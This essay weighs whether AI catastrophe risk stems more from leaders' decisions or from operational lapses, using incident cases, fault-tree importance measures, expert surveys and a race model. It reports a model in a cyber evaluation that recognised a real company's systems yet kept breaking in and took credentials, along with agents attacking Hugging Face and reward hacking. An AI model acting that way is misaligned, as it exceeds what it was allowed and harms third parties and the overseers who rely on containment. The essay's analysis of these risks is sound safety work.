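# Do AI catastrophes start with leadership choices or with operational lapses?

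## What are the two views, and what separates a choice from a lapse?

AI developers and the researchers who study them have warned for years that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. They disagree about where one would most likely begin. Some think most of the risk comes from what company leaders decide, such as how large a model to train, when to release it and how hard to race competitors. Others think most of it comes from how staff carry out the work, since a leaked model, an insecure server or a faulty test can undo a sensible plan. The answer affects where effort should go. If leaders' decisions are the main source of risk, outsiders need some power over them, through law or agreements between companies. If the main source is execution, funding should go first to security engineers and testers.

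In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a case that can support either view. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the company ran with an outside partner, Irregular. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, was supposed to be in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to other systems, and had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The exercise's fictional target also happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs the model could not reach the fictional target, found the real company online and broke into its systems, where it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run the model eventually identified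 the system as real in its written reasoning but continued.

Anthropic considers the incident closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Nobody at either company knew about the open connection, and a proper check of the network beforehand could have prevented the incident. But Anthropic had also run the model without the monitoring and misuse filters it uses on its public models, because it wanted to measure what the model could do unaided. Anthropic says that those safeguards would have blocked the attack, and that testing without them is safe only when containment works. Leaving them off was a decision, as was training a model that could break into a company.

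### The two views at their strongest

The case for leadership choices is that they affect how much damage a lapse can do. Companies misconfigure servers all the time, usually with little harm. The harm grows with the capability of the system that gets loose, and leaders decide how capable that system is and how soon it exists. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Writing about an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he says that more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment (a tendency to act against what their developers intend) could have done catastrophic damage. If he is right, the same lapse could be an embarrassment one year and a disaster a few years later because leaders chose to scale up. Slower development would then help even if staff kept making mistakes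 at the same rate. The argument is stronger if takeoff, the move from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, is fast, because that leaves little time to find mistakes before they do serious damage. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), faults the company's strategy as a whole, describing it as a race to the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control.

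Defenders of the operational view can answer that a decision protects no one until somebody carries it out. Suppose a company's leaders train a dangerous model and wisely decide never to release it. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run it, so after a single theft the decision is worth very little. People also make fatal mistakes without a race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites a military research facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk that faced no significant competitive pressure. In 1979 it released anthrax spores through a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and at least 66 people died. (Defenders of the leadership view would reply that the state had first decided to work with anthrax there.) Companies do stack protections so that one mistake is not enough, but a single cause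 can disable several protections at once, and such a common-cause failure can defeat the whole stack. People also dispute how much good operations can achieve. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Where choices and lapses enter a model's life

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer produces it in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from large bodies of data. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks in set environments and receives rewards based on its score. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Many developers also use a model in their own work before, or without, releasing it to the public, which is called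 internal deployment. Public release, if it happens, is the last stage. The stages overlap, and at each one leaders make decisions and staff can make mistakes.

| Stage | A leadership choice | An operational lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Spending enough computing power to make the model far more capable than the last one | A faulty filter that lets in weapons data which staff meant to exclude |
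| Reinforcement learning | Training on at full pace after signs of reward hacking | A bug in the scoring code that rewards the wrong behaviour |
| Testing | Allowing two weeks for tests that staff say need two months | A sandbox with an open internet connection |
| Internal deployment | Letting the model change the company's own code with little supervision | A permissions error that gives the model access to systems it should not reach |
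| Release | Fixing the date to match a competitor's | An upload that exposes the weights by mistake |

Reward hacking, which means earning the reward in training without doing the task as intended, shows how a lapse can become a choice. A gap in the scoring code is a lapse if nobody has noticed it, but if the people in charge see the model exploit it and carry on, they have made a choice.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a real case of the scoring bug. OpenAI researchers were training a model to give helpful, uplifting answers when they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while cleaning up the code. Training then rewarded the outputs it should have penalised. Overnight, the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and no one stopped it. The flipped sign was clearly a lapse. Leaving the run unattended is harder to classify, because it was a choice if a manager had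 decided that such runs didn't need monitoring, but a lapse if everyone assumed that somebody was watching.

### How others have divided the risks

The literature has mostly sorted AI risks by other criteria, and its categories include both choices and lapses. For some years the usual split was between misuse, in which people do harm on purpose with an AI system, and accident, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so people try to change a malicious person's motives or access, or to make an engineer more careful or competent. They argued that in many situations neither change would lower the risk much, because the incentives that produced the behaviour would remain. They called such causes structural and compared them to the slope in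 an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or hardly at all. On one reading, which historians still contest, this helped to bring on a war that many participants entered for defensive reasons.

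The structural account complicates the leadership view. A chief executive who speeds up because rivals are speeding up has still made a choice rather than suffered a lapse, even though a different chief executive might have made the same one. A person can therefore accept the leadership view and still doubt that better leaders would help much, if they would face the same competition.

Hendrycks and colleagues separate four sources of catastrophic risk and label the cause of each: malicious use (intentional); an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems (environmental or structural); organizational risks (accidental); and rogue AIs, the problem of controlling systems more intelligent than people (internal). The AI race seems to fit the leadership view. Organizational risks fit the operational view only in part, because they include choices as well as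 lapses, despite the label "accidental". The paper lists accidental leaks and theft of models alongside companies that fail to invest in safety research or suppress internal concerns, and a manager who suppresses a concern does so on purpose.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a later scheme, lists three causes of risk: misuse, misalignment and systemic effects. It puts races between developers, accidents and corporate indifference (a company's acceptance of known risks when profits are at stake) on a separate list of "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. This seems closer to the truth about both choices and lapses, because a decision to hurry or an unlocked server does harm only in combination with another danger, such as a model that pursues the wrong ends or a person who wants to use the model as a weapon. Grey and Segerie also warn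 that most real risks will combine several causes, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fitted no single category.

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the older division of AI existential risk ("x-risk") into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he says he expects reckless and negligent deployment by default wherever regulation is absent. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves the people who built and deployed the system, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. He also rejects "misuse" because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and comes from somewhat selfish people who will trade some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

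Several readers disputed Krueger's account of the word "accident". In the comments on his post, Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organization did wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes added that the presidential commission on the 1979 "accident" at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted to keep some way of distinguishing catastrophes that the people who switched on the AI wanted from those they did not. Krueger replied that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

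The readers are probably right about ordinary English, but Krueger's reply still holds because it shifts the focus from what people wanted to what they knew.

### A working rule, and the cases that strain it

What leaders knew separates choices from lapses better than what they wanted, since hardly any leader wants a catastrophe. A failure counts as a leadership choice if someone with authority over the matter knew of the risk and accepted it, and as an operational lapse if the outcome departed from what was intended. An accepted risk that ends badly meets both conditions, because nobody intended the bad outcome, so the question of what leaders knew has to come first. It also has to be asked about each step that led to the harm, not about the disaster as a whole. In Anthropic's test, the open connection was a lapse because neither company knew of it, while the missing safeguards were a choice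 because leaving them off was planned.

Lawyers use a finer scale. It runs from direct intent to oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect; recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of harm; negligence, where the person should have known; and accident, which nobody could have expected. Under the rule, the first three are choices and negligence is a lapse. The rule is weakest at negligence, where Krueger would object that a leader could escape the charge of having chosen the harm by staying ignorant. The remedy is to examine the earlier decisions that kept the leader ignorant. A leader who turns down an audit, or closes the team that would have reported the bad news, does so knowingly and has accepted the consequences of not finding out.

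Three kinds of case are hard to place even so.

Suppose a thief copies an AI model's weights through a hole that an understaffed security team never found. The hole is a lapse. Whether the team's small budget was a choice depends on what the leaders had been told. They accepted the possibility of theft if they approved the budget after the head of security told them it would not stop a capable thief, but not if they had honest assurances that it was enough. Many real budgets will fall between these cases, with a warning somewhere in a long document that the leaders may not have read.

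**Accepting a known defect.** Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made it a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had deliberately switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Switching off the brake was plainly a choice, but it was a leadership choice only if those who ran the company or the unit knew about it and let it stand. Otherwise the engineers made the decision under pressure from the leaders, and the rule provides no simple label for that case.

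A leader who cancels a test to meet a deadline, knowing what the test was meant to catch, has made a choice. If the leader cancels it in the mistaken belief that an earlier test checked for the same problems, the failure lies in how information moved through the company. If an engineer quietly skips the test because the deadline is fixed, that is a lapse, because the company has departed from its own plan. Even then, the leader who set the deadline may have had good reason to expect that someone would skip the test.

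It is also hard to say how specific a leader's knowledge must be for a failure to count as a choice. The leaders of frontier developers know in general that their models could cause a catastrophe, and Amodei has written about it at length. If general knowledge is enough, every AI catastrophe is a leadership choice and the operational view is false by definition. If the leader must have known of the exact fault on the exact server, almost no catastrophe is a leadership choice. A reasonable standard between these is that the leader knew of this kind of failure in this part of the work and had a real option to reduce the risk. People who agree on all the facts of an incident sometimes disagree about it because they apply different standards.

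Many catastrophes would need both a choice and a lapse. Stolen weights can do great harm only if somebody first decided to train a model capable of it. Some catastrophes would need neither. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of AI that becomes good enough at gathering and analysing data for one state to find another's hidden nuclear forces. A government that feared losing its forces might then escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system directly. The developers might have had no warning of that use, and every system might have worked as intended.

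## How can risk be divided between two causes when a disaster may need both?

If a catastrophe needs both a leadership choice and an operational lapse, preventing either one prevents the catastrophe, so defenders of each view can attribute it to the cause they emphasize. That makes it unclear what "most of the risk" means. The example below illustrates this with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

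Suppose a developer has a 1.8% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Of this, 1.0 percentage points come from paths that need both a reckless choice and a lapse. For example, leaders might train a dangerous model after hearing that their security is too weak for it, and a thief might then steal it through a server that someone forgot to lock. Another 0.5 points come from reckless choices alone, as when leaders release a model that they know can help people make weapons. The last 0.3 points come from lapses alone, as when leaders release a dangerous model because of a faulty test, but would otherwise have held it back.

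Ending reckless choices would remove 1.5 of the 1.8 points, or 83% of the risk. Ending lapses would remove 1.3 points, or 72%. The two shares add up to more than 150% because both include the joint paths. One person can therefore say that better operations would prevent most catastrophes, another can say the same about better leadership, and both can be right. They disagree only if one of them also claims that the other cause matters less.

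People could also count only the risk that each cause produces without the other. Choices would then account for 28% of the total risk and lapses for 17%, so neither would account for most of it.

### Making the shares add up to 100%

Dividing risk into shares that add up to 100% requires a rule for splitting the joint paths. The best-known rule is the Shapley value from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley devised to measure how much each member of a group contributes to what the group achieves, such as each voter in a coalition that passes a bill. A member's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the result when they join the group, taken across every possible order of joining.

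The example has only two orders. If choices come first, they add 0.5 points and lapses then add 1.3. If lapses come first, they add 0.3 and choices then add 1.5. On average, choices add 1.0 points (56% of the total) and lapses add 0.8 (44%). With two causes, this method gives the same result as dividing the joint path's risk equally between them.

The equal split follows from Shapley's axioms, one of which is that the rule must treat the members symmetrically, but the axioms don't establish whether the split describes a real system. Two engineers, Barlow and Proschan, had proposed a measure for machines that gives all the blame to the part whose failure brings the system down. *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) shows that this measure equals the Shapley value if nothing is repaired and every order of failure is equally likely.

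Neither condition fits AI development well. Leaders have to decide to train a model before anyone can leak it, so the lapse comes last on many of the paths to disaster that need both causes. If the lapse always came last, the last-straw rule, which blames the final cause, would assign 72% of the risk to lapses and 28% to choices. Blaming the first cause instead would assign 83% to choices and 17% to lapses. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint that people look too much at the last step before a harm is effectively an objection to the last-straw rule.

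| How to count the joint paths | Reckless choices | Lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 28% | 17% |
| Count them in full for both | 83% | 72% |
| Split them equally (Shapley) | 56% | 44% |
| Blame the last event, if that is always the lapse | 28% | 72% |
| Blame the first event, if that is always the choice | 83% | 17% |

Repairs also affect how often each kind of fault is the last straw. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip analyzed a system of three parts that break and get repaired at identical rates. The system goes down when the third part and at least one of the other two are broken. The third part's failure triggers about half of all system failures if the parts are rarely broken, but almost every one if they are broken nearly all the time. A developer's staff might close a security hole within hours while a reckless policy stays in force for years, so the last-straw shares would depend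 heavily on how long each kind of fault lasts.

### Fault trees and importance measures

Nuclear engineers face a similar difficulty because plants have so many backups that very few faults can cause an accident alone. They often draw a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works back through the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. In the invented example, an OR gate directly under the catastrophe has three branches, and the joint branch ends in an AND gate.

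A minimal cut set is a group of failures that is enough to cause the disaster, but only if all of them occur. If the failures are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities to get the probability of the set. When these set probabilities are small, analysts can add them to estimate the probability of the disaster, because two sets will rarely occur together.

The standard measures need a little more detail than the example has given so far. Suppose the leaders make the choice on the joint path in half of all years, and the matching lapse happens in 2% of years. Multiplying the two gives the 1.0%. The table compares only these two events and leaves out the separate choices and lapses that are enough to cause a disaster on their own.

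| Measure | Question it answers | The choice | The lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | How much higher is the risk if this event is certain than if it is impossible? | 2 points | 50 points |
| Fussell–Vesely | Given a catastrophe, how likely is it that this event contributed? | 56% | 56% |
| Risk reduction worth | How far would the risk fall if this event never happened? | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
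| Risk achievement worth | How high would the risk go if this event were certain? | 2.8% | about 50% |

The Birnbaum measure ignores how often an event happens and counts only how much the probability of disaster depends on it. In the example, leaders are reckless half the time, so about half of all lapses coincide with a reckless choice. A reckless choice usually does no harm because lapses are rare. *Reliability Importance Analysis*, a guide from the reliability software company PTC, recommends Birnbaum when the same effort would reduce the probability of any event by the same amount. Reducing the frequency of lapses from 2% of years to 1% removes half a percentage point of risk, while reducing the frequency of reckless choices from 50% to 49% removes only 0.02 percentage points.

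The Fussell–Vesely measure is the probability that an event contributed to a disaster, given that the disaster happened. Both events get the same score because they belong to the same cut set. For all choices together and all lapses together, the measure gives the same 83% and 72% as before. An event can contribute to a disaster without being necessary to it, because two cut sets could occur at once and preventing only one would not prevent the disaster. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip note that this difference is negligible in safety systems where such coincidences are very unlikely.

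The other two measures come from *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The report recommends risk reduction worth for deciding what to improve and risk achievement worth for deciding what to maintain. Analysts often state both as ratios. In the example, ending all reckless choices would divide the total risk by 6, and ending all lapses would divide it by 3.6.

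Risk achievement worth shows how much a developer depends on its security, which the percentage shares don't show. Good security makes lapses rare, so they may look like a modest problem, but the developer depends on that security even more if its leaders are reckless. If the lapse in the example became certain, the risk would rise about 28-fold. Someone could reasonably say both that leaders' choices contribute more to today's risk and that a failure of security would increase the risk most. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, an NRC advisory committee makes the general point that importance measures give different insights depending on how they are defined. It adds that engineers commonly use Fussell–Vesely and risk achievement worth, and Birnbaum only occasionally.

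All these calculations assumed that choices and lapses happen independently. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip warn that this assumption often fails in complex systems such as nuclear plants, because failures can share a cause and one fault can lead to others. It is especially doubtful here, because a leader who cuts the security budget makes lapses more likely. An analyst then has to extend the tree from the lapse to the decision behind it.

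### Tracing failures back to management

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford, developed a way to divide risk between causes for offshore oil platforms. Ordinary probabilistic risk analysis calculates the chance that a whole system fails from the chances of component failures and operator errors. It usually does little to explain why the component was weak or the operator made the error. Paté-Cornell (1990), in *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety*, argued that this gap leads engineers to look for technical fixes even where the failure began in the organisation.

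Paté-Cornell's *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* (1993) applies the method to a fire that killed 167 people on a North Sea platform in July 1988. She first broke the accident down into its basic events. She then asked which human decisions and actions had influenced each one, and what in the organisation had led people to decide and act that way. She concluded that the fire resulted from an accumulation of errors and questionable decisions, most of them rooted in the organisation's structure, procedures and culture.

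To forecast risk, an analyst estimates probabilities along the same chain: how often a given kind of organisation makes a certain error, how much that error raises the chance that a component fails, and how likely the platform is to fail as a result. Multiplying the probabilities along each chain and adding the results gives the overall risk. The analyst can then change one feature of the organisation, such as how carefully it reviews designs, and recalculate to see how much safer the platform becomes.

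Paté-Cornell and Bea (1992), in *Management Errors and System Reliability*, used this approach on jacket-type platforms, which stand on a steel frame fixed to the seabed. A conventional analysis tends to assume that builders followed a sound design, so it focuses on loads greater than the platform was meant to bear. Paté-Cornell and Bea found that such loads account for only about 5% of the probability of failure.

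The result doesn't support attributing the other 95% to management. That share includes platforms that failed because somebody designed, built or ran them badly, and a designer can make an arithmetic mistake that no manager knew about. "Organisational error" covers both leadership choices and operational lapses. The usual statistics on human error have the same problem, so a defender of either view could quote them. BSEE, the US regulator of offshore safety, attributes 60 to 80 percent of failures in marine systems to human error and gives Piper Alpha as an example, the same accident that Paté-Cornell traced mostly to the organisation.

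The method is still useful because it can show that an apparent lapse depended on a choice. Suppose a third of the 0.3 points of risk from lapses alone came from lapses that happened only because leaders had refused to pay for testing they knew was necessary. The analyst should then move 0.1 points to the joint paths. Ending reckless choices would now remove 89% of the risk, up from 83%, while ending lapses would still remove 72%. The Shapley split would shift to about 58% for choices and 42% for lapses. Tracing causes upwards can therefore increase the leaders' share without reducing the risk that good operations could prevent.

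The method is hard to apply to AI because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often a hurried schedule leads to one. Platform engineers have decades of failures to learn from, yet Paté-Cornell still called her estimates of the benefits of organisational changes coarse.

### The largest source and the best place for effort

Even if reckless choices were the larger source of risk, reducing them might not be the best use of the next million dollars. In *Risk analysis and risk management for offshore platforms* (1993), Paté-Cornell assesses a safety measure by how much the failures it targets contribute to the overall risk and how far the measure can reduce their probability. A large source of risk that hardly anyone can change may deserve less effort than a smaller one that is easy to reduce.

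In the invented example, suppose a programme of better security and testing could halve all lapses, removing 0.65 of their 1.3 points of risk. Suppose also that a campaign for more cautious leadership, at the same cost, could cut reckless choices by a tenth, removing 0.15 of their 1.5 points. The security programme would bring more than four times the benefit, even though lapses are the smaller source of risk. To match it, the campaign would have to prevent about 43% of reckless choices.

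The comparison could easily go the other way. One enforceable law might change the behaviour of every frontier developer, whereas security staff have to keep finding new holes, and each may be harder to find than the last. In engineering, PTC notes that redesigning a turbine blade for a slight gain is likely to cost far more than fitting a better O-ring, and for this reason it advises using importance measures only as guides.

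Paté-Cornell found that improving the design review of offshore platforms would cost about a hundredth as much as achieving the same gain in reliability by adding steel. Paté-Cornell and Bea also judged a better review more cost-effective than a stronger structure. Both results favour an organisational remedy over a technical one, but they don't show whether leaders or staff are the better target, because managers have to pay for a design review and act on its findings, and engineers have to do it well.

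The benefits of the two kinds of effort also overlap. In the example, ending reckless choices would have removed 1.5 percentage points of risk before the security programme, but would remove only 1.0 after the programme had halved lapses and brought the total risk down to 1.15%. The share of the risk involving a reckless choice would still have risen from 83% to 87%, even though the leaders had behaved no worse. One cause's share can grow just because the other cause has been reduced.

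### What experts can add

There is no record of AI catastrophes to count, so the main alternative is to ask people who study the risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

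The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. For each risk, each expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy. A purely financial disaster could therefore qualify without mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

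The category nearest to the leadership view is competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race to build and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its mean severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, which put it at the top of the list with two other categories: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changed (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With mitigations, their estimate fell to about 7%.

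Two categories resemble the operational view. One covers security vulnerabilities in AI systems and the tools developers use to build them. The other covers systems that lack the capability or robustness to work reliably. Neither was among the five most severe risks, so each had a mean severity of at most 3.44, the fifth-place score.

Much of this apparent support for the leadership view disappears once mitigations are included. With mitigations, all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five stayed above 10%. Security and robustness were not among those five, so both lie between roughly 5% and 10%, as does competitive dynamics at 7%.

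The categories are a more serious obstacle, because they don't separate choices from lapses. Competitive dynamics describes a pressure on developers, while security vulnerabilities describe a weakness in their systems, whatever its cause. If a company in a race neglects its security and a thief takes a model, the theft belongs in both categories. The definition of competitive dynamics also mentions the release of "error-prone systems". Dangerous capabilities, which had the highest chance of catastrophe among the five most severe risks (21.5%), can cause harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure.

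The ratings also can't be added up and turned into shares. Twenty-four risks at 5% or more each would come to at least 120%. The total can exceed 100% because one disaster can fall under several headings, just as the joint paths count towards both causes in the invented example. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

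Different people also rated different risks, because participants gave severity ratings only in areas where they claimed expertise. This included 68 people for competitive dynamics, 103 for security vulnerabilities and 127 for capability or robustness. People who study competitive dynamics may worry more about them. When all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8% choosing them, and competitive dynamics dropped out of the top five. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may be more concerned than other experts. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

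The experts also rated who was responsible for dealing with each risk, and they put developers of general-purpose AI at or near the top for almost all of them. These ratings don't help divide the risk either, because "developer" includes both the chief executive who sets a deadline and the engineer who leaves a server open.

The study offers only a hint about where to put effort. The experts expected mitigations to lower the figure for competitive dynamics by about 10 points, one of the largest falls they expected. This could mean that races are easier to restrain than many people assume, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a higher starting figure has further to fall, and that some mitigations may already be under way. They described mitigations only briefly, so participants may have imagined quite different policies. They did not ask which measures would work or what they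 would cost.

A survey designed for this dispute could be much shorter. It would ask for three probabilities of catastrophe: as things stand, if leaders made no reckless choices, and if staff made no lapses. In the invented example the answers would be 1.8%, 0.3% and 0.5%, and subtracting the last two from the first gives the 1.0% that needs both causes. Two more questions, about how much of each cause a given budget could prevent, would help decide where to spend it. The participants would first have to agree on what counts as a reckless choice, and the example of the underfunded security team suggests that this would take time.

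## Why might leadership choices account for most of the risk?

Existing surveys don't separate leadership choices from operational lapses, so the case that leadership choices account for most of the risk has to rest on argument and on how leaders have behaved.

### Capability sets the stakes

OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, and the economic damage was small. But in September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of stronger agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expects the potential damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He thinks there is little time because AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI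 is getting better at building the next generation of AI.

Amodei presents the botnet as a worry rather than a calculation. Damage on that scale would exceed Saeri and colleagues' financial threshold for catastrophic harm, but would not in itself mean mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

A example with invented numbers illustrates why capability could matter so much. Suppose a developer's sandboxes fail twice a year, and with its current models one failure in 10,000 would lead to a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then 0.02%. If one failure in 100 would lead to a catastrophe with the next models, the yearly risk would rise to 2%, even if the staff were just as careful. To offset that increase through better operations alone, they would have to cut failures from two a year to one every 50 years.

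The argument assumes that models don't become much better behaved as they become more capable, and OpenAI's most recent release gives little sign that they do. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's November safety report, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, these are the most capable models OpenAI has released for cybersecurity tasks, but on most alignment tests they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship from September. This is close to the combination that Amodei fears. Mowshowitz thinks the similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow.

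Someone who attributes most of the risk to operational lapses can accept all of this and still point out that the agents have to escape first, so perfect containment would make the capability harmless.

In practice, capability and containment are hard to separate. A more capable model can exploit weaknesses that an older one would have missed, so the same sandbox fails more often, and staff have to improve just to keep the failure rate from rising. Better models should also help defenders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

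The reply has also been weaker since the summer of 2026, because the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now know that their test environments have failed. Training much more capable models before fixing the problem would be a leadership choice by the standard set out earlier.

### Why rivals might take risks that none of them wants

Competition could explain why leaders would knowingly take more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a fixed maximum. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions make it less likely to win, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a team that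 wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

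Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both start with total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. If one team then lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected utility. But it now has a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety level, and its rival does the same.

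Winning becomes less valuable as the teams cut safety, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At a safety level of 0.5, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth only 0.005 to a team, the same amount it loses by cutting safety to get it, so neither team gains by cutting further. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now 50%. By their own measure, both teams are half as well off as they would have been with total safety.

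If the enmity is only 0.5, a team would gain 0.005 from the first cut and lose the same amount, so neither team has a reason to make it and the risk stays at zero.

Information about capability raises the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, and enmity is 1, each sets its safety level at half its capability. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

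Now suppose that each team knows both teams' capabilities. The leading team chooses the highest safety level at which its rival still has no reason to overtake. If it leads by 0.2 and its enmity is 1, that level is 0.2, because the rival could then catch up only by dropping all its precautions, which would make disaster certain. The average lead between two teams is one-third, so the risk is again 67%.

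The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, and ignorance is always safest. Enmity also affects whether public or private knowledge is riskier. When teams are less hostile, as in the second and fourth rows, they can be safer if everything is public than if each team knows only about itself.

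More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only teams with low capability cut corners in that situation, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

A higher µ also makes every version of the race safer, because skipping precautions then helps a team less relative to skill. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

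In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real research was close to the first column, because developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now compare their products within days of a release. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that in November 2026, an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. If such scores measure progress in the race, the companies are nearer to the third column, where a narrow lead goes with weak precautions. But the scores cover only released products, and developers still don't know how far away the finish is.

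### What the race leaves out

This model of a race in effect assumes that staff always do exactly what their leaders intend, so a team that chooses total safety never causes a disaster. The result illustrates how competition might push leaders towards danger, but it isn't evidence that their choices matter more than operational lapses.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the race has one finish line and that only the winner's precautions matter. Real developers release one model after another and can learn from each other's failures. An enmity of 1 is extreme if "disaster" means mass death, since few executives would consider a competitor's success as bad as that. The exact percentages are not very reliable either, because when two teams know only their own capabilities and µ is 1, the formula still gives a risk of about 33% as enmity approaches zero. Teams that don't care who wins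 have no reason to cut corners.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that teams may need to be safe in some respects for their AI to work in the real world, so precautions would sometimes help a team win. For example, a business customer would have little use for an agent that misreports what it has done. The objection is weaker for dangers that customers never notice, such as poor protection against the theft of a model's weights. The reader also suggested adding a government regulator to the race.

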